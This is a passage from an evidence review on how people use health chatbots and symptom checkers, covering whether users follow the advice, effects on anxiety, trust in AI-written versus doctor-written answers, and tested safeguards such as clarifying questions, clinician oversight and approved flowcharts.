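| See a doctor within 24 hours | 29.5% | 33.1% | 28.9% | 30.6% |
| Go to the emergency department | 15.9% | 10.5% | 14.2% | 23.7% |
| Call an ambulance | 9.3% | 4.9% | 6.6% | 11.5% |
| All levels | 100% | 29.2% | 100% | 34.3% |

About 66% of the chat users and 71% of the questionnaire users did not plan to do what the program advised. Of the 893 people told to call an ambulance, only 66 intended to. The other 827 may include people who planned to drive to the hospital instead and people who typed in symptoms out of curiosity. The program may also have been too cautious. No clinician reviewed the sessions, so it is unclear how many people ignored a real emergency and how many ignored a false alarm. Still, symptom checker users report following advice far more often when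 asked about their general behavior. In a British survey, 88% said they did so always or most of the time.

The chat users were more willing to accept advice at both extremes. The gap was widest for self-care, the decision lay people find hardest. Overall, 34.3% of chat users and 29.2% of questionnaire users planned to follow the advice they got. These figures exaggerate the difference because more of the chat users got self-care advice, which people readily follow. If the chat users had received the same mix of advice as the questionnaire users, about 31.8% of them would have planned to follow it, which halves the gap to 2.6 points.

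### Why choosing one's own version spoils the comparison

People who click "try chatbot" differ from those who click "start interview", and may be more curious, more patient, better at typing or less worried. Weighting for age and sex does not remove these differences. The groups also dropped out at different rates. Of the people who began a chat, 54% finished it, compared with 73% for the questionnaire. Among those who finished, 31.2% of the chat group reported their plans, compared with 5.9% of the questionnaire group. The results therefore describe about 17% of the people who started the chat and 4% of those who started the questionnaire.

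An invented example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose the interface makes no difference, and calm people accept self-care advice 90% of the time and worried people 50% of the time. If calm people make up 30% of the respondents who used the questionnaire and 88% of those who used the chat, then 62% and 85% respectively will plan to look after themselves, almost exactly the published figures. Only a very uneven split would produce the whole gap this way, so the chat version may well have had some effect, but a milder imbalance could easily produce half of the gap.

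The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that the chat changed anyone's plans. Unlike Cotte and colleagues in Portugal, they didn't ask what people had intended before the session. Random assignment would fix self-selection if the researchers also followed up the people who dropped out. In Portugal, only 45% of people went on to do what they had planned after reading the advice, so even good data on intentions would leave much unknown about what people do.

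### Using AI before a consultation

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 Chinese adults who could describe a specific time they had asked AI about symptoms, then surveyed another 546 people online.

The interviewees mostly asked about problems that were bothersome but not clearly serious, such as skin irritation, stomach trouble or a low fever, often at night or when they were alone. They used AI to judge how urgent the problem was, decide which hospital department to visit, and look after themselves in the meantime with wound care, pain relief or medicines from a pharmacy. Long waits, distance, cost and difficulty taking time off work made AI attractive as a first step.

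Some interviewees said AI had pushed them toward care. One had assumed a problem would go away by itself until AI advised prompt treatment at a major hospital. Another, who might previously have taken nothing, now at least bought medicine. Others, who tended to worry, said AI had kept them from overreacting. Ding and Wang call this combination "calibrated illness appraisal", by which they mean that AI brings both careless and anxious people closer to a sensible view.

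The interviews can't establish that idea because they are the users' own accounts, and someone wrongly reassured by AI might not know it yet. Two-thirds of the interviewees were aged 18 to 25, and all had responded to recruitment notices on Chinese social media.

The survey measured the same idea with statements that people rated from 1 to 5. People who rated the quality of AI's answers one point higher scored 0.57 points higher on calibrated appraisal. Among people who gave AI the same quality rating, those who scored one point higher on appraisal scored 0.35 points higher on taking an active part in consultations, such as by asking questions. Ding and Wang report the product of these two numbers, 0.20, as the indirect link between how people rate AI's answers and how actively they take part.

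The appraisal statements covered whether AI had helped people judge their symptoms more reasonably and recognise in time when they needed care. They measure how well people think they judged, not whether a doctor would have agreed, so "calibrated" is too strong a word for the result. People who like AI will also tend to rate every statement about its benefits highly, and this alone could produce much of the correlation. Ding and Wang don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

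The survey can't show whether people avoided care either. Participants had to have used AI for symptoms and seen a clinician in the previous six months, though not necessarily about the same problem. This excluded anyone who had relied on AI and stayed away from clinicians altogether. About two-thirds had a chronic disease that needed regular monitoring or treatment, so most would have been seeing doctors anyway.

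The interviewees mostly thought AI had helped in the consultation. One had tooth pain at night and learned from AI that rinsing the infected area might be an alternative to having the tooth out. The next day the dentist recommended extraction, but agreed to try rinsing when the patient asked. Many others hid that their questions came from AI. One feared the doctor would take using AI as a lack of trust and treat them differently. Those who did mention AI generally described a constructive response.

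### Single cases of harm and benefit

The best-known case of harm is a bromide poisoning that doctors in Seattle described in 2025. A 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Bromide builds up in the body, and doctors stopped using it as a sedative decades ago because it can cause psychiatric symptoms. The man came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and later hallucinated. He recovered with treatment.

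A man ate bromide in place of salt for three months after consulting ChatGPT. His doctors never saw the conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, it mentioned bromide without a specific health warning and without asking why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride in some uses, such as cleaning, so the answer the man received may have been correct for a slightly different question. Draelos and colleagues found the same kind of failure when chatbots answered without finding out who was asking. The man also had his own theory about salt and bought the bromide online, so the chatbot was one cause among several.

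Individual cases also show benefits. One of Ding and Wang's interviewees had a radiating pain that, according to AI, could be shingles, a viral infection of the nerves. The first doctor saw no rash and recommended an extra breast examination, which found nothing wrong. Another doctor later confirmed that shingles can cause such pain. The patient then lost some trust in the first doctor, a little unfairly, because it is reasonable to rule out breast disease when no rash explains the pain.

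Neither kind of story can be used to calculate a rate of harm, which requires both the number of people harmed and the number who asked. A case report describes only one person who was harmed. A single published poisoning could be the only such case among West Health's 66 million monthly users. It is also compatible with one serious harm for every 10,000 users, or 6,600 a month, if doctors hardly ever recognise the cause and write it up. Journals favour strange cases, which is why the sodium bromide case became famous. They are less likely to publish a case of someone who waited two days too long with appendicitis after a reassuring reply, although that kind of harm is probably far more common. Doctors also find it harder to link a harm to a chatbot when patients conceal their use of AI.

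Stories of benefit have their own bias, because someone whose chatbot named a disease that doctors had missed is more likely to talk about it than the many people who got a wrong suggestion and ignored it. Polls are a better guide, although they count only what users noticed. In the West Health survey, 22% of recent users said that AI had helped them identify issues earlier, 19% that it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 11% that it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. The 11% would not include users who followed dangerous advice without recognising it, and some users who thought a test was unnecessary may have needed it.

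### What medical records could add

None of these polls and studies checked people's answers against medical records. The closest precedent is the Portuguese study by Cotte and colleagues, which linked a symptom checker's advice to later visits. A similar study of a chatbot would need to record what the person asked, what the chatbot replied, and what care followed, if any.

Hospitals and family doctors hold only the last of these, and they seldom record that a patient consulted AI first. Comparing total visits before and after chatbots arrived would be even less informative than Simpson and colleagues' analysis of NHS 111 online, because that service started on a known date in each area, whereas chatbot use has grown gradually and everywhere at once.

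The companies are better placed to track what users do after a conversation. OpenAI now lets adults in the United States connect their medical records to ChatGPT, so if users agreed, it could in principle compare a conversation about chest pain with an emergency visit two days later. People who connect their records probably see doctors more often than most, so researchers would still learn little about users who have no doctor.

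## Anxiety, reassurance and trust in chatbot answers, 2024 to 2026

Linked records could show where people went after asking a chatbot, but not how worried they were. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people with symptoms to a chatbot or a search engine and compared their anxiety. The Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues had a control group that mostly searched the web, but its stated outcomes were the conditions people named and the care they chose. *Alexithymia and Cyberchondria*, a scoping review from May 2026, included no studies that directly examined chatbots or similar tools. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality*, from October, concludes that there is no direct evidence yet that generative AI causes cyberchondria. There are a few experiments on related questions, some surveys of people who already use chatbots, and several theories about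 how a conversation might affect worry.

### Experiments that measured anxiety

The best model for the missing experiment is *Do Dr. Google and Health Apps Have (Comparable) Side Effects?*, which predates ChatGPT. The researchers gave 147 people, nearly all students, a standard hyperventilation test that caused real bodily symptoms. They then randomly assigned them to google the causes, use a medical app to diagnose the symptoms, or wait. Afterwards, those who googled or used the app had more health anxiety, a worse mood and a stronger feeling that they needed a doctor than those who waited. Google and the app had about the same effect.

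Levine and Mehrotra found no average change in anxiety after web searches, but their participants were imagining a relative's illness. The students had the symptoms themselves, which is closer to real life. However, the waiting group had nothing to keep their minds on their symptoms, so the other groups may have become anxious from dwelling on theirs rather than from what they read. A fourth group that asked a chatbot would have tested the effect of chatbots directly.

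Trials that used chatbots have mostly involved patients awaiting surgery. In *ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, a pilot trial, patients whose consent process for a knee replacement included ChatGPT averaged 10.48 on a hospital anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21, compared with 12.75 in the control group. Five days after the operation, the gap was about the same (8.33 against 10.71).

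*Comparison of preoperative education by artificial intelligence versus traditional physicians* reports a trial of 75 patients awaiting surgery for urinary stones. All had a standard consultation 12 hours before the operation. A third then spent half an hour asking ChatGPT questions, a third did the same with the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot, and a third had another session with a urologist. Anxiety fell after the sessions, but because every group got extra time for questions, the trial can't show how much it would have fallen without that extra time.

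These trials make it plausible that a conversation can calm a frightened person, but the patients already had a diagnosis, a surgeon and a date for the operation. Someone with an unexplained pain has none of these, and a chatbot can't honestly offer the same certainty.

In *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written explanations without any conversation. They randomly assigned 803 people on a paid-task website to read either a real brain scan report or ChatGPT's plain-language version of it. People who read the plain version scored slightly higher on a seven-point quiz of understanding (5.78 versus 5.61). Anxiety was almost identical in the two groups (3.24 with the plain version and 3.23 with the original).

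People who understood the report better also tended to be more anxious, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.18). Alarifi and colleagues suggest that clear language may not be enough without context or reassurance from a clinician. Alternatively, some participants, who earned 25 cents each and were reading about someone else's brain, may have skimmed the report, understood little and so found nothing to worry about.

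In *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System*, from July 2026, patients and relatives read ordinary heart ultrasound reports and then AI-written plain versions. Anxiety rose after the ordinary report and fell after the plain one. Because everyone read them in the same order, some of the fall may just be initial anxiety fading with time. The researchers say their design can't establish cause.

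### Surveys of people who already ask chatbots

In *Generative AI use before medical visits*, Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026) surveyed 1,044 Polish adults recruited mainly through Instagram. The 519 who had used AI before a medical visit rated how much the information had increased their anxiety about their health, giving an average of 3.75 on a scale from 1 to 5.

That figure is high, but the question asked only about increases in anxiety, so people whom the chatbot had calmed could not report it. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions* reports that when White and Horvitz asked Microsoft employees about both effects, 50.3% had been calmed by looking up symptoms and 38.5% had been made anxious by online health information. Asking only about increased anxiety would have made web search look mostly harmful.

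The Polish respondents who trusted AI more reported less of an increase in anxiety (a rank correlation of −0.54). Believing an answer may comfort people, but age could produce much of the correlation. Average trust fell from 4.21 out of 5 among people aged 25 to 34 to 1.76 among those aged 65 and over, and older people tend to have more serious reasons to look up symptoms. The causation could also run the other way, if people come to distrust a chatbot that frightens them.

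AI use led 35.5% of these people to contact a doctor sooner and 18.7% to delay, while 14.3% decided not to go and 31.6% reported no influence. Wójcik and colleagues didn't ask whether the symptoms were serious, so it's impossible to say which of these decisions were good. The sample was also young and keen on AI, and 84% had used AI for health.

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, published in October 2026, surveyed patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital. Patients with anxiety disorders were more likely than others to use chatbots, even after adjustment for age and sex. They also used them more often and were more likely to report that a chatbot had helped in a personal crisis. The researchers list several possible explanations, including a search for reassurance, and caution that finding a chatbot helpful is not the same as getting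 better. The survey covered mental health, not physical symptoms.

None of these surveys shows that chatbots cause anxiety, because anxious people have more reason to ask medical questions, as the older studies of web search also found.

### Whether one answer ends the search

A chatbot might reduce worry by giving one answer that fits the person's description, so that they stop searching before they read about serious illnesses such as brain tumours. Decent evidence suggests that people do stop. In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), participants answered health questions using both a chatbot and a web search engine. They mostly moved from search to chat to get better or more relevant information, and from chat to search to verify the chatbot's answers. Many accepted the chatbot's information without checking it. They answered 61.4% of the questions correctly, slightly below the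 65% in an earlier study in which different people did the same tasks with only a search engine.

The study shows how people settle on an answer but not whether they feel better afterwards. A reply that lists the worst diagnoses first can unsettle someone who was fairly calm. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that overcautious AI health answers are themselves harmful, describes a test question about complications of a medical procedure. Google's AI Overview and Perplexity both gave replies that could have increased anxiety unnecessarily.

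The same paper cites a 2016 study in which people with little health anxiety felt relieved after checking symptoms online, while highly anxious people felt worse. People who spent longer checking also felt more anxious during and afterwards. A tool that shortens sessions could help if long sessions cause some of that anxiety, but it's at least as likely that worried people keep checking for longer.

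### Asking again

For someone prone to health anxiety or obsessive–compulsive disorder, an answer may not settle the worry. Clinicians describe a loop in which a frightening thought leads the person to ask for reassurance, the reassurance brings brief relief, and the relief makes them more likely to ask again. The person never learns that the fear would have passed without an answer. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, from September 2026, argues that chatbots fit easily into this loop because they are fast, patient and agreeable. A spouse eventually gets tired of being asked whether a mole looks different, and a search engine can't respond to follow-up doubts such as "yes, but what if".

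Chatbots also give a worried person a practical reason to ask again, because the same question can get different advice, as Kopka and colleagues found in their repeated runs. Someone told first to rest at home and then to see a doctor may ask a third time to settle the conflict.

This account is well grounded in the psychology of OCD, but there is little evidence that it happens with chatbots. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026) gives the most detailed record, which comes from one person. A researcher who has panic attacks studied three years of their own ChatGPT use and, with colleagues, compared 43 sequences of symptoms, questions and help-seeking. Some conversations ended while the symptoms or the search for help went on, and an unfamiliar symptom could bring the uncertainty back. Someone reading only the chat logs would have thought those episodes had ended well. Panic attacks are an especially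 hard case because they can feel like heart attacks, so asking the same question may be a habit on one day and a sensible precaution on another.

Nobody has yet followed a large group of anxious users to see whether they ask questions more often over time, though the chatbot companies hold logs that could be used to find out.

### Agreement with the user's own theory

People often already have an explanation in mind, and a chatbot that accepts it could reinforce needless fear or false reassurance. The Oxford participants who asked about stress and got replies about stress show how this might happen, as do the relatives' remarks that shifted some of ChatGPT Health's advice. *Position* describes an AI tool that answered a question about the symptoms of disputed conditions without mentioning the dispute. By contrast, the models that Hua and colleagues tested nearly always corrected a patient's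 risky plan. Chatbots may be better at correcting dangerous plans than at questioning mistaken assumptions.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) come closest to answering whether agreement changes what people believe. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults conversations in which a fictional person asked for health advice. Some saw advice that fit common expectations, such as going to the emergency room with chest discomfort. Others saw accurate advice that went against those expectations, such as treating the discomfort as acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

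Participants rated the expected advice as more credible than the surprising advice (3.46 against 3.12 on a five-point scale). The gap was 0.48 points for chest pain and 0.20 for a question about eggs and cholesterol, so people were most reluctant to believe surprising advice when the stakes were highest. This bias is fairly safe for chest pain, because the expected advice is also the cautious advice. But it suggests that a chatbot would struggle to persuade a frightened person to stay at home, even if that advice were correct.

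Landrum and colleagues used fixed messages about an invented patient, so they did not test what happens when a chatbot repeats a user's own theory back over several turns. No one appears to have measured that for physical symptoms.

### Trust when the author is hidden

An answer can only reassure someone who believes it, and two much-cited studies on belief seem to conflict. In the first, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI answers, and by their ratings 56% had high accuracy and 44% had low accuracy. Shekar and colleagues then picked 30 AI answers of each kind, along with 30 by doctors, and ran three experiments with about 100 lay people each, in which every participant read ten answers.

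In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, participants rated the answers without being told the source.

| Average rating, source hidden | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
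| Trustworthiness, 1–5 | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice, 1–5 | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical care, 1–5 | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated the accurate AI answers significantly more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the less accurate ones about the same as the doctors'. The differences in the bottom two rows were small enough to be due to chance.

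The "low accuracy" group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. An answer fell into it if three of the four physicians replied "maybe" when asked if it was accurate, even if none said no. The results therefore show that lay people can't distinguish good answers from doubtful ones, which is worrying, but they are weaker evidence that people would follow dangerous advice.

The doctors' answers were hasty website posts. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. In a paragraph full of technical terms, the doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drain. GPT-3 replied in one smooth sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Participants rated the doctors' answers as harder to understand, which may explain part of the preference for AI.

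### Trust when people are told who wrote the answer

The second experiment, reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, *Nature Medicine*, 2024), used four exchanges about colonoscopy, agoraphobia, acid reflux and giving up smoking. ChatGPT drafted the replies and a physician edited them. All the participants read the same text, but a third were told that it came from a physician, a third from an AI, and a third from a physician and an AI together.

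In the first study, with 1,050 people from about 60 countries, those who believed a physician had written the advice rated it as more reliable and more empathetic, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The groups found it equally easy to understand. The second study, with 1,230 people chosen to resemble the UK population, showed the same pattern, and people were also less willing to follow the advice when they thought AI was involved. Labelling the advice as coming from both AI and a physician did not restore trust.

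The effects are modest. With a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, a random member of the physician group will give a higher rating than a random member of the AI group about 58% of the time. The label also didn't reduce curiosity. When offered a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% of the AI group saved it, compared with 19.3% of the physician group.

### Why the two results are compatible

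In the experiment that produced their headline result, Shekar and colleagues varied the text and hid who wrote it, which tested how AI writing comes across. Reis and colleagues kept the text the same and varied the stated author, which tested how people react to the "AI" label. People can like AI writing and still rate it lower once they know where it came from.

The third experiment by Shekar and colleagues supports this reading. They randomly assigned participants to see answers labeled as coming from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. Participants trusted the accurate AI answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's than under either other label. Most other ratings barely changed, but with about 33 people per label, the experiment could easily have missed effects as small as those that Reis and colleagues found with 350 or more.

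Professionals seem to have the same bias. Physicians who knew which answers came from AI rated them below the doctors' answers, while a separate group who did not know found no significant difference. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the two groups. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, mental health clinicians couldn't tell AI advice from expert advice and gave higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written.

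Someone who opens ChatGPT knows that it is an AI and also reads its fluent prose, so both effects apply. Landrum and colleagues told participants the source, so their results give some idea of the balance between the two. Advice from a human nurse scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT and 3.13 for an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. Participants still rated both AI sources above the midpoint for competence and trustworthiness. Landrum and colleagues say that the message's content outweighed its source. Content and source had effects of about equal size on credibility, but content clearly mattered more when participants judged whether the patient should take the advice.

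None of these ratings came from people who had chosen to ask a chatbot about their own symptoms. People who distrust AI most presumably don't ask, so the penalty for the AI label is probably smaller among actual users. Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were sceptical of doctors tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent (r = 0.18). They did not rate ChatGPT, the only one of the two they could have used at home, any higher (r = −0.04).

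## Safeguards that have been tested, 2025 to 2026

Trusting a chatbot helps people only if its advice suits their case and they use it sensibly. Since 2025, researchers have tried to make both more likely by changing what the chatbot asks, which rules it follows or who watches the conversation. The table starts with the safeguards that real people have used.

| Safeguard | Tested on | What it improved |
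|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing details | 130 people with their own health questions; 13,917 users of a fitness app | Users' ratings; accuracy of the suggested causes |
| A doctor watching every chat | 98 clinic patients | Unknown, as there was no comparison group |
| Approved flowcharts | Simulated patients | No comparison with an ordinary chatbot |
| Prompts that copy human decision-making | 45 written cases | Accuracy, almost entirely in self-care cases |
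| An instruction to ask before advising | Four scripted cases | Order of questions and advice |

None of these studies measured whether lay people became better at choosing a level of care. The clearest improvement of that kind is still the 11-point gain from Ada in the German trial, but Ada is a symptom checker, not a safeguard added to a chatbot.

### Asking for missing details

Users in the Oxford trial often left out symptoms that mattered, so an obvious remedy is a chatbot that asks for them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google built, the Wayfinding AI. Google started from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model, and used written instructions and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the wanted behaviour) to make it ask about the user's situation.

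The team developed it through three rounds of interviews with 33 people, who brought their own health questions. In the first round, eight of ten people preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before it answered over one that answered at once. In the second round, the chatbot gave an answer and asked questions in the same reply, and only one of ten participants answered its questions directly. The replies were long, the questions weren't always in the same place, and some people didn't notice them. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions to consider". Current chatbots may have the same problem, since several of the first replies that Hua and colleagues collected also combined advice with questions.

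The final version therefore showed the conversation and the chatbot's questions on the left of the screen and the best answer so far on the right. The answer changed as the user gave more detail.

In the main experiment, 130 US adults asked both the Wayfinding AI and ordinary Gemini a health question of their own, in random order, and spent at least three minutes with each. The Wayfinding AI asked a specific question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for ordinary Gemini. Conversations about the cause of a symptom lasted about five turns with the Wayfinding AI and three with ordinary Gemini.

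Participants were more satisfied with the Wayfinding AI on five of six measures. In a direct comparison, they preferred it for helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, how well it fitted their situation and how well it understood their goal. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal or which one they would choose next time. The last result matters because the safeguard works only if people keep using it. Answering the chatbot's questions takes effort, and someone who wants a quick answer can open a different one.

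The two chatbots also differed in layout, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the split screen. A bigger limitation is that the researchers told participants not to treat the replies as advice or act on them. The ratings show that participants valued the questions, but the researchers didn't record whether participants would have gone to a doctor, or whether a doctor would have agreed. Sayres and colleagues leave the effect on care-seeking to future work.

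*SymptomAI* tested the same idea on a much larger scale, randomly assigning Fitbit users to five versions of a chatbot. The plain version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with an instruction to keep to health topics, let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The second asked a fixed set of questions that doctors learn in training, such as when the symptom began, where it is and how bad it is. The third could skip questions that didn't apply. The last two chose their own questions. One updated its list of possible causes after every message, and the other only at the end.

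The researchers counted a result as accurate if the chatbot's first five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant reported receiving from a health professional. All four versions that interviewed the user were significantly more accurate than the plain one, by 27.6% on average. The two that followed the doctors' list were right 77.5% of the time and the two that chose their own questions 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Interviewing the user at all seems to matter more than how the chatbot picks the questions, which is encouraging because a standard list is easy to write and check.

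Random assignment gives this comparison less protection against bias than the study's size suggests, because only 1,228 of the 13,917 participants (9%) reported a diagnosis, and clinicians assessed 517 of those cases. People whose symptoms cleared up before they saw anyone had no diagnosis to compare, so the study doesn't show whether interviewing helps with the minor problems that call for self-care. Some participants had also been diagnosed before the chat and may have described their illness in terms they had picked up from a doctor.

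Clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists than the chatbot, but they were at a disadvantage because they could not ask their own questions.

Even a large gain in this measure might not improve users' decisions. In the Oxford trial, about half of the users whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition did not name one afterwards. A user given an accurate list of five causes still has to decide which one fits and what to do about it.

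### A doctor watching the conversation

A clinician can catch mistakes that a patient would miss. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested a strict form of clinician oversight in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (*The Lancet*, October 2026). The study ran from April to November 2025 at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. It used Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a chatbot that runs on Gemini models.

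Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took their history, summarised it for them to correct, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, using tentative wording and disclaimers. A physician watched each conversation live by screen sharing and could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the chatbot caused serious distress, if its advice could cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked. Afterwards the same physician talked to the patient and corrected any errors. A different doctor always saw the patient at the appointment, and received the transcript and a summary.

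Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended their appointment. No physician had to stop a conversation, but with 100 conversations, the true share that would need to be stopped could still be as high as about 3%. That would affect many people if a chatbot had millions of users.

The preprint describes three occasions when physicians stepped in without stopping the chat. In one, the physician asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. In another, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, AMIE had referred to a past operation as if it were still to come. The first two concerned urgency, which a chatbot needs to judge correctly for people using it at home.

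Accounts of the published version give higher counts. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, AMIE made something up in one conversation, and clinical information was added in five. A doctor later rated another conversation "somewhat harmful" because a possible cancer diagnosis on the list had made the patient anxious, even though AMIE had worded its suggestions cautiously and a physician had spoken to the patient straight afterwards.

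Doctors established the final diagnoses from the records eight weeks later. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 of 98 cases (56%), and the right diagnosis was among its first three suggestions in 73 cases and its first seven in 88. Doctors who compared AMIE's work with the clinic staff's, without knowing which was which, rated the lists of diagnoses about equally good but judged the staff's plans for tests and treatment more practical and better value. AMIE's plans were only for research, and neither patients nor clinic staff saw them.

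Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the transcript helped doctors prepare in 33 of the 44 visits for which they had read it and answered the survey. In another 16 visits, the doctor hadn't had a chance to read it. In the Berlin trial of Ada, two in five doctors had not looked at the app's report, so a safeguard that relies on busy doctors reading something will often fail at that step.

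Google, whose parent company paid for the study, presented the results under the headline *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that AMIE improved those relationships or anything else about the visit. The randomized Berlin trial, which had a comparison group, found no difference in patients' satisfaction with the consultation.

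The study provides even less evidence about self-triage. Clinic staff had already decided that none of these patients needed emergency care, and all of them had booked an appointment. The researchers also excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health problems or could only use a phone. Participants accounted for fewer than one in ten of the clinic's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period and tended to be younger than its usual urgent care patients.

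Brodeur and colleagues concluded, in the published version that Hits Radio quotes, that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, added that the study cannot show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision. Ordinary chatbots also can't provide live supervision. In the study, one physician watched one patient at a time and then stayed to talk, which takes up much of the working time that a chatbot might save. The approach could work in a clinic that reviews transcripts afterwards, but the study did not test that weaker form of supervision.

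### Approved flowcharts and added rules

Having doctors approve the rules beforehand is a cheaper way to bring in medical judgment. *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes TriageMD, a chatbot built around 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family medical guide. Each chart covers a complaint, such as abdominal pain in adults, and uses yes-or-no questions to reach a recommendation, from self-care to emergency care.

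TriageMD uses three programs, each built on a language model. The first picks a chart based on the person's age, sex and opening sentence. The second classifies each reply as yes, no or neither, and the third rewrites the next question in friendly language. The advice comes from the charts, which a doctor can read or edit, and not from the language models. TriageMD works much like NHS 111 online, except that people can answer in their own words.

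TriageMD was tested only on material written by language models. Given 2,000 simulated opening sentences, it chose the right chart 84.7% of the time. The right chart was among its three closest matches 95.3% of the time, and Liu and colleagues suggest showing all three to the user. That would help only if users can tell which one fits, and Oxford participants did little better than chance when choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

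TriageMD handled 99.1% of 37,200 simulated replies acceptably. It was most likely to err on the shortest replies, misreading 1.9% of them and moving on as if they were clear. Vague replies caused fewer such errors because it usually detected the vagueness and stayed on the same question.

Errors add up over a conversation. If a chart takes five questions and TriageMD handles each reply correctly 99.1% of the time, it will get all five right about 96% of the time. Combined with the 84.7% chance of starting on the right chart, that gives about 81% overall. The real figure could be higher, since a wrong chart may still give the right advice, as when the charts for chest pain and breathlessness both send an emergency to hospital. It could also be lower, because accuracy depended on which model simulated the patient. TriageMD chose the right chart for 90.6% of the opening sentences written by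 GPT-4o but only 79.6% of those written by a small Gemini model. Real patients misspell words, mention two problems at once and start with the wrong one. In the Oxford study, simulated patients did much better than real ones even with the same chatbots.

These tests also measured only whether the program found a chart and followed it, not whether the chart's recommendation suited the patient. Traditional symptom checkers follow their rules perfectly and still advise caution too often.

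*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) found, with a triage tool for emergency departments, that rules can make a language model worse. The study compared a model that worked from written instructions alone with a version that also had to follow added rules. Both sorted 10,030 cases from real hospital records on a five-level urgency scale that nurses use.

| | Instructions only | Instructions plus rules |
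|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Under-triage | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Over-triage | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Most urgent cases placed too low | 67.1% | 85.1% |

The added rules more than doubled under-triage and did little to reduce over-triage, but they made the tool more consistent. When the researchers ran 40 cases 20 times each, the version with rules always gave a case the same urgency level, while the version without them sometimes changed its answer.

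The version with rules also wrote shorter replies that scored as easier to read on an automatic test. But clinicians and two raters without medical training found the longer replies clearer. Readability formulas may therefore be a poor guide for developers trying to make advice safer for lay people.

The study shows that developers can't assume approved rules are a safeguard until they have compared the tool with and without them. It tested only one set of rules, in cases from people who had already come to an emergency department, so it doesn't prove that TriageMD's flowcharts would do harm. Liu and colleagues compared different ways of finding a flowchart, but in the tests described here they did not compare TriageMD's final advice with an ordinary chatbot's.

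### Instructions that change how a chatbot reasons

Companies can also change a chatbot's behaviour by giving it hidden instructions before the user types anything. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel based such instructions on research into how people make decisions with incomplete information. Most instructions that ask a model to reason step by step resemble logical deduction, but experienced people tend to make decisions differently in uncertain situations.

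Kopka and Feufel tested three prompts on ten ChatGPT models, using the same 45 forum cases as the study of 22 model versions and running every combination ten times. The first prompt, based on the theory of recognition-primed decision-making, instructed the model to check whether the situation resembled a familiar one, pick the action that usually fits, and imagine carrying it out to see whether it would work. The second followed the data-frame theory, in which a person starts with a provisional explanation, looks for information that supports or contradicts it, and changes the explanation if necessary. The third, a default prompt, only instructed the model to choose a level of care.

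| Prompt | Right overall | Self-care cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 63.3% | 13.4% |
| Recognition-primed | 67.6% | 29.8% |
| Data-frame | 66.7% | 24.6% |

Almost all the improvement came from the 13 self-care cases, where models that had rarely or never recommended self-care began to do so. Accuracy on the other 32 cases, calculated from the published percentages, stayed at about 83% to 84% with every prompt.

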